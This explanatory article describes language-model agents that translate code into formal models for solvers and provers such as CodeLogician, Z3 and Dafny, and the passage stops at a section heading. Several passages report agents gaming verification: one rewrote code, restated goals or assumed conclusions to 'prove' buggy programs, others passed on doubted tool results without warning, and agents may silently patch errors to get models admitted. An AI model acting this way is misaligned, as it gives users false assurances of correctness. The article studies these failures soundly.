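# Language-model agents that write formal models and leave the reasoning to solvers and provers

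## Background: specifications and the engines that check them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or system design behaves as intended. It starts from a formal model, which describes the program in a language with exact mathematical meaning, and a specification, which states precisely what the program should do. A reasoning engine, a program that decides logical questions by fixed rules, then checks whether the model meets the specification. For most of the field's history, specialists wrote the model, the specification and often much of the proof by hand. Language models can now do much of that writing. Some agents built on them, such as Imandra's CodeLogician, answer questions about code by writing the model and the question and passing both to an engine, which does the reasoning.

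### Tests and proofs

*Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a small function that computes the discount on an order. A premium customer gets 20 on orders above 100 and 10 on all others. A standard customer gets 10 on orders above 100 and nothing otherwise. Suppose the shop has promised that a premium customer never gets a smaller discount than a standard customer would on the same order.

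A tester might compare the two discounts at amounts of 50, 100, 101 and 500, and the promise would hold each time. But the amount can be any integer, and these tests check only four. If a later edit gave standard customers 25 on orders above 5,000, all four tests would still pass while the shop broke its promise on every one of those orders. A tester who knew about the edit would add a test at 5,001, but without that knowledge it is hard to tell which amounts to test.

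A proof instead considers two cases, amounts above 100 and all other amounts. The original function gives 20 against 10 in the first case and 10 against 0 in the second. The two cases cover every integer, so these two comparisons prove the promise for infinitely many inputs. The promise is a verification goal, a true-or-false property of a formal model that someone claims holds for every input. A concrete input on which the goal fails is a counterexample.

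*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes tests and proofs as complementary. Tests catch bugs quickly and with little effort, but they give confidence rather than the guarantee a proof provides. Tests characteristically miss bugs when the person who wrote them shares a wrong assumption with the person who wrote the code, since both then expect the same wrong answer.

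### What a specification contains

Most specifications of a single function have two parts. The precondition defines which inputs are valid, and the postcondition defines what must be true of the output when the input is valid. For the discount function, a reasonable precondition is that the amount is not negative, and a postcondition is that the result is between 0 and 20. The usual notation, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, is {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds afterwards. The specification does not restrict what C does on inputs that violate P.

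Reasoning about loops and long-running systems also requires invariants, which are conditions that are true at the start and that every step preserves. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team proved an operating-system kernel correct. One of its examples is a scheduler queue stored as a doubly linked list, where the invariant is that every back link points to the right node. The proof has to cover the rest of the kernel as well as the functions that edit the queue, because a stray pointer write anywhere could destroy the list. About 80% of the properties the team proved concerned preserving invariants. The proof also has to allow for some invariants failing briefly, for instance while a new node is half inserted.

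A specification can also be another program. De Moura points out that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification of a fast one. The task is then to prove that the two always give the same result.

### Solvers, provers and model checkers

An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes in some unknowns and a formula about them, which may involve numbers, arrays and similar data. It gives back values that make the formula true, or the answer that no such values exist, or "unknown". The best-known solver is Microsoft's Z3. A solver of this kind searches for one example, whereas a verification goal is about every input, and negation connects the two. As Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, part of the Z3 documentation, explains, a formula is true for all values exactly when its negation is true for none. To prove the shop's promise, one therefore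 describes a broken promise and has the solver look for it:

```
(declare-const a Int)
(define-fun premium  () Int (ite (> a 100) 20 10))
(define-fun standard () Int (ite (> a 100) 10 0))
(assert (< premium standard))
(check-sat)
```

Here `ite` means "if, then, else", and the fourth line requires an amount `a` at which the premium discount is the smaller one. If `a` is above 100, this requirement becomes 20 < 10, and if `a` is 100 or less, it becomes 10 < 0. Both are false, so the solver returns `unsat`, which proves that no such amount exists. With the faulty edit, the third line would give 25 for amounts above 5,000. At 5,001, for example, the requirement would become 20 < 25, which is true, and the solver would return such an amount as a counterexample.

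To check whether two functions are equivalent, a solver should search for inputs on which their results differ. It is easy to write the query the wrong way round, so that the solver searches for inputs on which they agree. In an example on a University of Washington course slide, a solver given such a query compares a function that adds two numbers with one that multiplies them. It finds 2 and 2, which doesn't establish whether the functions are equivalent. A query for differing results could return 1 and 1, which shows that they are not.

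A theorem prover takes in definitions, a statement about them and, in many systems, guidance towards a proof. It returns either a checked proof or the goals that remain open. Provers are especially useful when a split into finitely many cases is not enough. One example is the claim that a function adding up the discounts on a list of orders never returns a negative total. Lists can have any length, so the proof uses induction. The total for the empty list is 0. If the total for some list is not negative, one more order adds at least 0, so the longer list's total is not negative either. In harder cases, someone has to find the right statement to prove by induction. Klein and colleagues write that this style of proving requires human intervention and creativity but is not confined to finite state spaces. ImandraX, the engine behind CodeLogician, can unroll recursive functions to a limited depth,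 which is automatic and good at finding counterexamples, and it can also attempt a full proof by induction.

In provers such as Lean, people can trust a proof of 100,000 lines that nobody has read because a small kernel, a few thousand lines of code in de Moura's description, checks every step. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person, a search heuristic or a language model produced the proof. Lean's project page (2026) lists separately written kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself, so users can check the same proof with more than one kernel.

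A model checker takes a state machine and a property, and explores the states the machine can reach. The property often concerns time, for example that two processes are never both inside a section of code that only one may enter at a time. If the property fails, most model checkers return a trace, the sequence of steps that leads to the failure. *Turing Lecture*, a retrospective by the method's founders, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, reports that some people use model checking only for these traces.

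### The languages

Each engine reads its own language, and five of them recur in work with language models.

IML, the Imandra Modeling Language, is the input language of ImandraX. It is a subset of the programming language OCaml without side effects, so a function can affect the rest of a program only through its result. Lin and colleagues stress that an IML model is both a runnable program and a piece of logic one can reason about.

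TLA+ is for designs rather than code. Lamport's *A High-Level View of TLA+* places it "above the code level", and its users typically describe concurrent and distributed systems with it. A TLA+ model consists mainly of a formula for the permitted initial states and a formula for the permitted steps between states. Its model checker, TLC, searches the reachable states for one that breaks an invariant or from which no step is possible. *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, by Lamport, Matthews and colleagues, explains that when an invariant is broken, TLC prints a shortest sequence of steps that leads to the violation.

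Lean is both a programming language and a theorem prover, popular with mathematicians and with builders of AI systems for mathematics. Rocq, called Coq until recently, is an older prover of the same general kind. Xavier Leroy used it to prove a C compiler, CompCert, correct. Verus verifies programs written in the systems language Rust. The programmer writes specifications and proofs in Rust, next to the code, and an SMT solver does much of the checking before the program runs.

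De Moura, who co-wrote Z3 and then created Lean, thinks AI should not rely on push-button solvers. He argues that a solver that answers only pass or fail gives an AI nothing to learn from, and that proofs that depend on a solver's heuristics often break when the solver changes or when someone rewords a specification without changing its meaning. The first objection is too strong, because a counterexample is much more informative than "fail". The second is harder to answer, particularly for an agent that must repeat its checks after every code edit.

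### What the engines cannot settle

Some questions have no general method of solution, and the classic example is whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a program h could always determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. One could then write a program d that takes a program x and uses h to check whether x halts when given its own text as input. If h returns yes, d loops forever, and if h returns no, d stops. When d is run on its own text, whatever h returns about that run is wrong, so h cannot exist. Forge's *Undecidability (Briefly)*, a chapter of a textbook on formal methods, explains that a tool that analyses arbitrary programs must therefore give up one of three things: always finishing, never certifying a falsehood, or certifying every truth.

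An algorithm exists that settles every question about integers with addition alone, but none can exist once multiplication is included. The discount query above multiplies nothing, so it can be settled, but that guarantee does not extend to queries that multiply an unknown quantity by an unknown price. Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, also from the Z3 documentation, warns that on nonlinear formulas Z3 may return "unknown" or run without end, though it does solve many of them. Users therefore set a time limit, and the engine either proves the goal, refutes it with a counterexample, or leaves it undecided. An undecided result means only that the engine did not settle the goal, which may be true or false.

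The same documentation includes a less obvious warning that Z3's integers are mathematical integers, which have no largest member, whereas a 32-bit integer in a running program wraps around or overflows. A proof in Z3 that a + 1 is greater than a may therefore not hold for the program. Z3 also allows division by zero and leaves the result unspecified. A careless translation of a program into Z3 can thus lead to a correct proof that does not apply to the program's actual arithmetic.

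Model checkers face a different obstacle, the number of states. A system of n processes with m states each can have mⁿ states in all, so ten processes with ten states each can have ten billion. TLC also needs a finite instance, so the user has to choose how many processors or messages to include. Lamport and colleagues describe using it to check the protocol that keeps copies of memory consistent across Alpha EV7 processors. The largest instance they could feasibly check had three processors, one cache line and two data values. It had about 12 million reachable states and at first took several days to check. Before TLC existed, they had found a bug in the previous generation's protocol while writing a proof by hand. The simplest scenario that exposed the bug needed four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages, which they considered too large for any exhaustive search.

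### Why proofs stayed rare

seL4 is the standard example of what formal verification can achieve and how much work it takes. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. Klein and colleagues proved that its C code does exactly what an abstract specification describes. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has 200,000 lines, written for the prover Isabelle. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with 9 spent on tools and libraries and 11 on seL4 itself. The team expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take about 6 person-years.

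Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the kernel's C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Many were simple typos and misreadings, some of them serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. The proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct, and it left out 1,200 lines of start-up code, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. Later proofs extend to the binary. Changes could also require a lot of proof work. One simple new system call took a day to build and less than a week to re-verify, but a set of features that cut across the whole kernel took 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

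In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that seL4 required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code, and guesses that only a few hundred people worldwide can write such proofs. He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, especially since users bear much of the cost of bugs.

### What language models change

Much of this expert labour consists of translating code into a formal model, an English requirement into a specification, or a proof idea into a script that a prover accepts. Language models are good at translation, and their fabrications do little harm in proof scripts because, as Kleppmann notes, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent tries again. In December 2025, he thought that a human specialist still had to guide the process. By the end of February 2026, de Moura had reported that a general-purpose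 model had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean and, with minimal guidance, proved that decompression always recovers the original data.

No such check exists for the model and the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for the company Runtime Verification, observe in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof establishes only that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. The checker cannot establish whether the definitions match the program or whether the theorem expresses what anyone wanted. People make mistakes in specifications too. Engineers on the EV7 project found about 70 errors in their own TLA+ specification, most of which were introduced during translation from informal documents.

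Klein and colleagues wrote in 2009 that a cynic might say their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They conceded the point, but replied that the specification was simpler to reason about and, in the same notation, a third of the size of the C code. That only helps if somebody does reason about it. If a language model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reads the first two, the proof again shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification.

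## How the work is divided between language model and reasoning engine

An agent that delegates its reasoning answers a question in three steps. The language model translates the question q into a formula φ, which contains the formal model of the program and the property at issue. The engine decides φ and returns a verdict v. The language model then turns v into the answer the user reads. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) calls these steps formalization, decision and narration.

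For the shop's promise, Z3 returns `unsat`, and the user should see the answer "yes". A fixed rule, which Huang and Deng write as ρ, converts the verdict into the answer: `unsat` means that the property holds, and `sat` means that it fails. The rule is easy to get backwards because `unsat` sounds negative.

The answer is right if three conditions hold:

- The formula is faithful, so that ρ turns the correct verdict on φ into the true answer to q.
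- The engine is correct, so that v is the correct verdict on φ.
- The report matches the verdict, so that the user reads ρ(v).

The proof is by substitution. The user reads ρ(v), v is the correct verdict on φ, and ρ turns that verdict into the true answer. The engine guarantees only that v is correct for φ. Many engines also produce a certificate of this, such as values that anyone can substitute into the formula or a proof that a small checker can replay, so the user doesn't have to trust the engine. The certificate doesn't show that the final report is correct.

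An answer can also be right when the conditions fail, because two errors may cancel. If the language model writes the shop query the wrong way round, Z3 returns `sat`. If the language model then misreads `sat` as showing that the promise holds, its answer is correct by accident. A high score on a set of questions is therefore weak evidence that the formulas were faithful.

Most of CodeLogician's procedure belongs to the first step, writing the formal model. According to Imandra's *CodeLogician Agent*, the agent collects variable types and library calls, rewrites loops as recursive functions, generates an IML model and submits it to ImandraX. ImandraX admits the model if its types are consistent and no definition is missing, so it can admit a model that doesn't match the source program. The agent then extracts verification goals from comments in the source code, and ImandraX tries to prove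 or refute them.

### Is the result always positive?

Imandra's tutorial for CodeLogician opens with a Python program of two short functions. In IML they look like this:

```
let f x = x * x
let g x = if x < 0 then f x else x
```

A comment above `g` asks the agent to verify that the function "always returns a positive value", and CodeLogician turns the comment into a verification goal. At least two goals fit the English:

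```
verify (fun x -> g x > 0)
verify (fun x -> g x >= 0)
```

If x is negative, `g` returns x², which is at least 1 because x is an integer. If x is 1 or more, `g` returns x. Both goals hold in these two cases. If x is 0, `g` returns 0, so the first goal is false, with 0 as its only counterexample, and the second is true for every integer.

According to the tutorial, ImandraX confirms the goal. The tutorial does not print the goal, but a correct engine cannot have proved `g x > 0`, so the goal must have been `g x >= 0` or some other true statement. A user who reads that `g` is verified to return a positive value might then divide by the result, and the program would crash when the result is 0. The mistake would be in the formula if the user meant "greater than 0", or in describing `>= 0` as "positive" if the user needed only "at least 0", but not in the engine's proof.

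The proof also depends on the source language. Python's integers, like the model's, have no largest value. With Java's 32-bit integers, the same function would return a negative number at x = −46,341, so even the weaker goal would be false for the program.

### Reporting the verdict

Language models usually report a plain verdict correctly. Huang and Deng gave a checked verdict to five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters and asked for the conclusion. With neutral prompts, four models always got it right. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed the conclusion in 4 of 240 cases.

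An undecided goal is easier to misreport, because the system may tell the user that the program has a bug when the prover has only failed to find a proof. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a function that should add 1 to every element of a list and return the average. A buggy version adds 1 to the total instead. Lahiri's system uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Dafny cannot prove the buggy version correct. To show that the program is wrong, the system also picks the list [0, 0], on which the program returns 1/2 instead of the specified 1, and has Dafny prove that the specification fails on that input.

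Agents can also report too confidently. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes experiments in which web searches, sub-agents and code execution returned incorrect results. The agents sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning. A solver's result for a given formula deserves more trust than a web search, but an agent would still mislead the user if it noticed that its formula left out a case and reported "proved" anyway.

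For yes-or-no questions, Huang and Deng recommend replacing the language model in the last step with a few lines of ordinary code that apply ρ to the verdict and print the result. This guarantees the third condition. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) had already used fixed rules in *LOGIC-LM* to translate the simpler solver results into answers. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on agents for power networks, takes a similar approach to numbers. It scores a system by the share of reported numbers that match a tool's output within a set tolerance. For runs that fail verification, it also measures how often the system withholds its numbers and states the cause.

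A simple rule can print the answer only where the engine's verdict determines it. In the benchmark that Lin and colleagues built for CodeLogician, some questions are about the conditions under which a system behaves in a certain way, and a language model has to compose the reply from the engine's results. A reasonable compromise is to print the goal and the verdict exactly as the engine received and returned them, with the model's explanation underneath. A user of `g` would then see `g x >= 0` next to the word "positive" and could notice that the goal also allows zero.

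### Neighbouring methods

Several other methods also combine language models with something that looks like rigour. They differ in what settles the question.

In the simplest arrangement, the language model writes prose in the form of a proof. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave an agent a template with places for premises, an execution trace for each test and a formal conclusion. The agent had to determine, without running the code, whether two patches would pass the same tests. On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. On one pair from the web framework Django, the agent without the template assumed that a call to `format` used Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the name and found that Django defines its own `format`, which makes one of the patches crash. *FM-Agent*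 (2026) follows Hoare's method even more closely. Its language model writes in English what is true after each program statement, then judges whether the last condition implies the specification.

In both systems the language model makes every judgement, so no step has an engine's guarantee. Ugare and Chandra chose prose because full formalization requires a formal semantics for the languages and frameworks in a repository, which they consider impractical for arbitrary code. Their Django case also shows a limit of formalization, because it depended on looking up what the name `format` referred to, which no solver does. An agent that modelled `format` as the built-in function could have obtained a valid proof that the patches agree.

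Running generated code is a form of testing. A script that evaluates `g` from −1,000 to 1,000 refutes `g x > 0` but cannot prove `g x >= 0`. A model that writes code also has to work out a procedure for solving the problem, as Pan and colleagues point out, whereas a solver needs only a description and does the search itself.

Lin and colleagues distinguish CodeLogician from "verification-as-filtering", in which a language model produces code, a specification or a proof and an engine then accepts or rejects it. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter for answers about code. An agent first answers in prose, for example that two snippets are equivalent. A language model then extracts the answer's claims as logical facts, and an engine checks whether those facts imply the property in question. The filter caught 6 of 8 wrong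 judgements about equivalence. In a separate set of 20 bugs involving uninitialized variables, it validated the agent's reasoning in 13. It did not check whether the extracted facts were true of the code, which Sistla and colleagues left to future work.

When such a filter rejects an answer, the user learns that the argument was faulty but still has no answer to the original question, whereas an engine that refutes a verification goal gives a counterexample that answers it. Sistla and colleagues started from prose because a language model can work on source code as it stands, without build files, and is good at ignoring irrelevant detail. Lin and colleagues reply, in effect, that filtering leaves the model's own reasoning as approximate as before. That is fair, but for a single yes-or-no goal the two designs differ less than their contrast suggests. They differ more when the user wants something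 that the language model could not have proposed for checking, such as a complete list of the cases a function distinguishes.

Agents that write proofs themselves, for instance in Lean, also take over the search. The checker keeps the second condition as secure as before, but an agent that can edit the proof may also edit the theorem. Lahiri tested this on 206 small Python programs, half of them buggy. One agent only had to produce a Dafny program that included the specification and passed the verifier. It "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In 57% of the unsound proofs it rewrote the code, in 35% it restated the goal with its own helper functions, and in 8% it assumed what it needed.

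Lahiri's own system separates the stages. The language model formalizes the library functions and the precondition before it sees the specification, and translates the program without feedback on whether a proof succeeds. The system then freezes the program, the precondition and the goal before letting the model search for a proof. It proved 72 of the 103 correct programs and 5 of the 103 labelled buggy. One of those five was supposed to return the largest element of a list but returned a number one too large. The language model had written its definition of Python's `max` by copying the buggy loop, so the specification contained the same error and the proof was valid. Freezing the formula prevents an agent from changing what has to be proved during the proof, but it doesn't correct errors already in the formula.

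*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify. Its agents write queries for Z3 over several turns, read the results and revise the queries. An agent ends the session with a separate "finish" action, giving whatever answer it considers sufficiently supported. A good query tests exactly whether a claim follows from some premises, which requires that the premises can all be true together and that they cannot all be true while the claim is false. The first condition is needed because contradictory premises would otherwise prove anything. But the interface does not require the final answer to agree with Z3's last verdict.

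To test whether an agent delegates its reasoning to a solver, we can ask if reversing the solver's verdict would necessarily reverse the agent's answer. It would when code mechanically prints the verdict as the answer. When the model answers through a "finish" action, it may or may not, so such an agent delegates its reasoning in some sessions and only consults the solver in others. Ganguly and colleagues made agreement more likely by training their agents to imitate only sessions that combined a correct answer with a substantial query that Z3 had decided. They labelled sessions that reached the correct answer with weak formal support "Silver", which suggests that agents can easily be right without strong support from the solver. Their benchmarks also include commonsense questions, where the model has to supply many of the premises itself and Z3 can confirm only that the answer follows from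 what the model wrote.

### The argument for dividing the work

Lin and colleagues defend the division on the grounds that language models translate well and cope with incomplete information, while engines, given a formal model, reason exactly. Their argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

The argument starts from the claim that some questions about programs depend on every possible input, as any question with "always" or "never" in it plainly does. It doesn't apply to many other questions programmers ask, such as why a function exists or whether its name is misleading, because those don't depend on every input.

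The division of work also assumes that a language model reasoning in prose cannot be relied on to cover every case. Sistla and colleagues give the example of a C++ loop that continues while `str[i] != 0 && i < len`. The program reads `str[i]` before it compares `i` with the length, so a starting index beyond the end of the string causes an invalid read. In several runs, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the access safe because of the comparison, but in other runs they answered correctly. Those models are old, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes, but the argument still holds because a reader cannot easily distinguish a complete case analysis in prose from one with a gap.

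Lahiri's results support this weaker version. A language model that judged the 206 programs directly was right about 148 (72%). The Dafny system, which uses proofs, gave a verdict on only 128 but was right about 118 of those (92%). Whether the Dafny system is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

The safest of the premises is that engines decide formulas correctly. The tradeoff is that they leave some formulas undecided, and people or agents then spend time trying to prove them.

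The argument then holds only if the language model is better at writing a faithful formula than at answering the question directly, and that varies with the question. The shop's promise takes one line to state and covers infinitely many amounts, so the translation is easy compared with the reasoning. For the Django patches, the reasoning was trivial once the agent knew which `format` the code called, and it would have needed to know that to write a faithful formula too. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) compared solver use with plain prompting and step-by-step reasoning on 77 scheduling, seating and similar problems, using two open-weight models, and found no uniform advantage for the solver. Ganguly and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which translating problems for a solver lowered accuracy when the formula misrepresented the problem.

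Even if language models made as many errors in formulas as in prose, the division could still be worthwhile, because a formula can be easier to inspect. A reader can see in a second that `g x >= 0` allows zero, while a paragraph arguing that `g` is "positive" may hide that ambiguity. This advantage shrinks for a large formal model with dozens of definitions, and disappears if nobody reads the formulas.

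### Bembenek's objection

Bembenek (2025), in *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc*, agrees that language models and symbolic algorithms should work together but objects to how developers combine them. Developers usually chain calls to the two, so each piece of data is at any moment either text for the model or a symbol for the algorithm. When a symbolic result passes to the language model, nothing guarantees that the model interprets it exactly. For example, it might read `>= 0` as "positive", which excludes zero.

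Bembenek's other complaint is about loops in which the language model proposes a solution, a checker rejects it with feedback, and the model tries again. These loops resemble established algorithms such as counterexample-guided synthesis, where each counterexample permanently rules out candidates. A formula with n true-or-false unknowns has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so a guesser that never repeats a rejected assignment finishes after at most 2ⁿ guesses. A language model may repeat a rejected assignment any number of times, so the loop is not guaranteed to end even though the number of possible assignments is finite.

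Developers can limit the number of attempts. By default, CodeLogician stops after three failed attempts to get a model admitted and asks a person for help, so the loop ends even if no model has been admitted. Better feedback may also help. *From Errors to Proofs* proposes returning the smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold at once, instead of a bare error message, though the language model may still fail to use this information.

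These problems can keep the tool from making progress or finishing, but they don't affect soundness, because the checker still rejects invalid proofs. For a user who can wait or accept "undecided", the objection is mainly about the time and computation used. It is more serious for anyone who needs to know in advance that the tool will finish.

As an alternative, Bembenek proposes "neurosymbolic transition systems", in which a language model guides a symbolic algorithm. When the algorithm permits several next steps, the language model's current guess at the solution influences which one it tries. If the search contradicts the guess, the language model receives that information and guesses again. The combined system can take only steps that the algorithm allows, so if the algorithm always stops within k steps, the combined system does too. The evidence for the proposal is limited to a proof-of-concept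 test in which ChatGPT produced correct derivations for one type system. The design suits proof search and program synthesis, where symbolic algorithms already exist. It is less useful for formalization, because no symbolic algorithm with useful guarantees translates a requirement such as "always returns a positive value" into the formula its author intended.

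## Turning source code into a formal model

Unlike an English requirement, source code has an exact meaning, because the programming language determines what each statement computes. Either a language model or a program with fixed rules can therefore translate code into a formal model, and CodeLogician uses a language model.

Imandra (2025) launched CodeLogician in March 2025 for Python, with Java and COBOL planned. The February 2026 paper by Lin and colleagues still gives Python as the input language. The package's page, Imandra's *CodeLogician*, lists three ways to use it. A coding assistant such as Claude Code can write the IML itself, run it and consult the documentation about any errors, or it can pass a file or directory to CodeLogician's own agent to translate. A server can also monitor a project and formalize files as people edit them.

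### From a loop to a recursive function

One of Lin and colleagues' case studies is a program that nets trades, which means that it reduces a list of payments between several parties to one balance for each party. Its central function, slightly shortened here, loops over the trades and updates a dictionary of balances:

```python
def calculate_net_obligations(trades):
    net = {}
    for t in trades:
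        net[t.payer_id] = net.get(t.payer_id, 0.0) - t.amount
        net[t.receiver_id] = net.get(t.receiver_id, 0.0) + t.amount
    return net
```

The agent first collects type information from the program's annotations and infers any types that are missing. IML gives every variable one fixed type, so a Python variable that starts as `None` and later holds a string needs a type that covers both cases. The agent also notes library calls and mathematical functions that are hard to formalize and looks up relevant examples in a curated database.

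Next it rewrites whatever IML cannot express directly. The loop changes `net` on every pass, which an IML function cannot do. The loop body therefore becomes a function from the old balances to the new ones, and the loop becomes a recursive function that applies it to each trade. A translation by hand looks like this:

```
type trade = { payer_id : string; receiver_id : string; amount : real }

let rec add id d net = match net with
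  | [] -> [(id, d)]
  | (k, v) :: rest ->
      if k = id then (k, v +. d) :: rest
      else (k, v) :: add id d rest

let step net t =
  add t.receiver_id t.amount (add t.payer_id (0.0 -. t.amount) net)

let rec run net trades = match trades with
  | [] -> net
  | t :: rest -> run (step net t) rest

let calculate_net_obligations trades = run [] trades
```

Here `[]` is the empty list, `t :: rest` is a list whose first element is `t`, and `+.` adds real numbers. A list of pairs replaces the dictionary, and `add` either updates a party's balance or appends a new pair. `step` is the loop body, and `run` is the loop. If A pays B 10 and B then pays C 4, `run` starts with no balances, has A at −10 and B at 10 after the first payment, and ends with A at −10, B at 6 and C at 4.

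The recursive form makes induction straightforward. Each step subtracts an amount from one balance and adds the same amount to another, so it leaves the sum of all balances unchanged. The sum starts at 0, so it is 0 after any number of trades.

Models of long-running systems follow the same pattern. A model of a stock exchange, for example, puts all the exchange's stored data into one value, the state. A step function takes the state and an incoming message and returns the next state, and a recursive function applies the step to a list of messages. Since the state can contain lists of any length, such a model usually has infinitely many states, but a proof by induction can cover all of them.

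The translation above also replaces Python's `float`, which rounds, with IML's `real`, which represents real numbers exactly. If A pays B 0.1 and then pays C 0.2, Python stores A's balance as −0.30000000000000004, and the three balances add up to about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. The program therefore violates the property that the proof by induction correctly establishes for the model. Lin and colleagues report that CodeLogician identified the rounding problem in this program, but ImandraX could not have refuted the goal on a model with exact reals.

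### Getting the model admitted

The agent then submits the IML to ImandraX, which mechanically translates each model into logic using the formal semantics Imandra has given IML. Only the step from Python to IML depends on the language model.

Besides checking types and looking for missing definitions, ImandraX requires every recursive function to terminate on all inputs. Imandra's *Proving Program Termination* explains why with the example f(x) = f(x) + 1. If the engine accepted this definition as true, subtracting f(x) from both sides would give 0 = 1, and one can prove anything from a contradiction. To show that a function terminates, the engine looks for a quantity that shrinks with each recursive call and cannot shrink forever. For `run`, this is the length of the list of trades. The engine finds such a quantity automatically for most common patterns, and users can supply one for the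 rest.

The same page gives an example of a rejected definition, which with shorter names is:

```
let rec total n =
  if n = 0 then 0 else n + total (n - 1)
```

According to the error message, the problem is the call `total (n - 1)`, and nothing decreases when `n` is not 0. A computation that starts at −1 continues to −2 and −3 and never reaches 0. If the test is `n <= 0` instead, the engine accepts the function.

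CodeLogician's agent uses error messages like this one to revise the model before resubmitting it. But the obvious repair can make the model less faithful. Suppose the rejected version accurately translated a Python loop that runs `while n != 0`. The program would run forever on −1, while the repaired model returns 0, so the repair would hide a real bug. It would be better for the agent to tell the user that the program may not stop, or to accept the repair but add the precondition `n >= 0` to every goal about the function. Lin and colleagues say that type errors also often correspond to logical inconsistencies in the original program. An agent whose immediate aim is to get its model admitted has an incentive to remove such errors without reporting them.

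### Choosing the level of detail

Lin and colleagues describe the finished model as functionally equivalent to the program "at the chosen level of abstraction", and that choice determines which properties can be proved. Imandra's *Thinking Formally* gives the example of a C program that allocates and frees memory while sorting a list of integers. Proving that the result is in order requires a model of only the integers and the comparisons, but the model must also describe the memory manager if the proof is to show that the program never reads memory it has already freed. The model without the memory manager is much simpler, but a proof that its output is sorted doesn't rule out a crash in the C program.

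The tool is meant for application software such as business rules and data processing, which the agent can translate directly. For more abstract descriptions, Imandra recommends a specialized language with its own translator into IML. Each line of the Imandra Protocol Language, the company's language for trading interfaces and similar systems, translates into about ten lines of IML. A specialized language is worthwhile when many systems share the same structure, since the translator has to be written only once.

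CodeLogician is not intended for machine instructions or code close to the hardware. ImandraX can reason about them only after someone has modelled the machine that runs them, because that model defines what each instruction does. Imandra built such a model for the virtual machine that executes programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Lin and colleagues also leave memory safety and database injection attacks to specialized analysers. Other language-model systems do work on low-level code, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

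### Code that the model leaves out

Most programs call libraries or services whose code the agent doesn't translate. CodeLogician has three ways to represent them, which Imandra compares to the stand-ins programmers write for outside services when testing.

By default, the agent introduces an opaque function, which has a type but no known behaviour. Imandra's example is a program that calls Python's random number generator and returns 1, 2 or 3 depending on the number. With new names, its model is:

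```
let random : unit -> real = () [@@opaque]

let pick () =
  let r = random () in
  if r >. 0.4 then 1
  else if r >=. 0.0 then 2
  else 3
```

ImandraX can prove that `pick` returns 1, 2 or 3, because this holds whatever `random` returns. It cannot prove that `pick` never returns 3, because the model allows `random` to return −1, which Python's generator never does. With opaque functions, some goals that are true of the program therefore fail on inputs or values that could never occur. A model that contains opaque functions also can't be run, so it can't be used to generate test cases.

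Lin and colleagues write that reasoning with opaque functions remains sound, but this is true only if the function's arguments include everything its result depends on. An IML function always returns the same result for the same arguments, so in the model above, two calls to `random ()` return the same number. One could therefore prove that a program that draws two random numbers always draws the same number twice, which almost never happens in Python. An earlier version of Imandra's example gives `random` a seed argument, which solves the problem if the model passes a new seed to each call. Clocks, files and network services need similar treatment.

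The second option is to add an axiom, a statement about the opaque function that the engine may use without proof. With an axiom that `random` returns a number between 0 and 1, ImandraX proves that `pick` returns 1 or 2. With a narrower axiom, that the number lies between 0 and 0.3, it proves that `pick` always returns 2. That proof is valid, but its conclusion is false for the Python program, where `random` returns more than 0.4 most of the time. The engine cannot check an axiom against the library because it has no access to it. If two axioms contradict each other, the engine can prove any goal that relies on both.

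An advantage of axioms is that they are written down, and Imandra's example shows which axiom each proof uses. A reader can then check a short list of assumptions about the library, which is much easier than looking for assumptions that a language model made without stating them while translating.

The third option replaces the unknown function with an approximation that the engine can compute. For the sine function, CodeLogician uses the first six terms of its Taylor series, a polynomial that ends with x¹¹/11!. This makes the model executable again but introduces some error. For x between −1 and 1, the error is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But at x = 10 the polynomial is about −1,057, while the sine is about −0.54, so anyone who uses the approximation has to restrict the inputs.

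Within a suitable range, a proof about a polynomial approximation of sine also applies to sine itself if it leaves enough room for the error. If the error is at most ε, proving that the polynomial is at least c + ε proves that the sine is at least c. This is less simple when the program branches on the result. With a test such as `if sin(x) >= 0.5`, a tiny error near the threshold can select the other branch, which may return a completely different value.

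CodeLogician has commands that suggest axioms or approximations for an opaque function. Whether to use them should depend on the question. If a goal holds whatever the library returns, leaving the function opaque is safest because it requires no further assumptions about the values.

### What the agent stores

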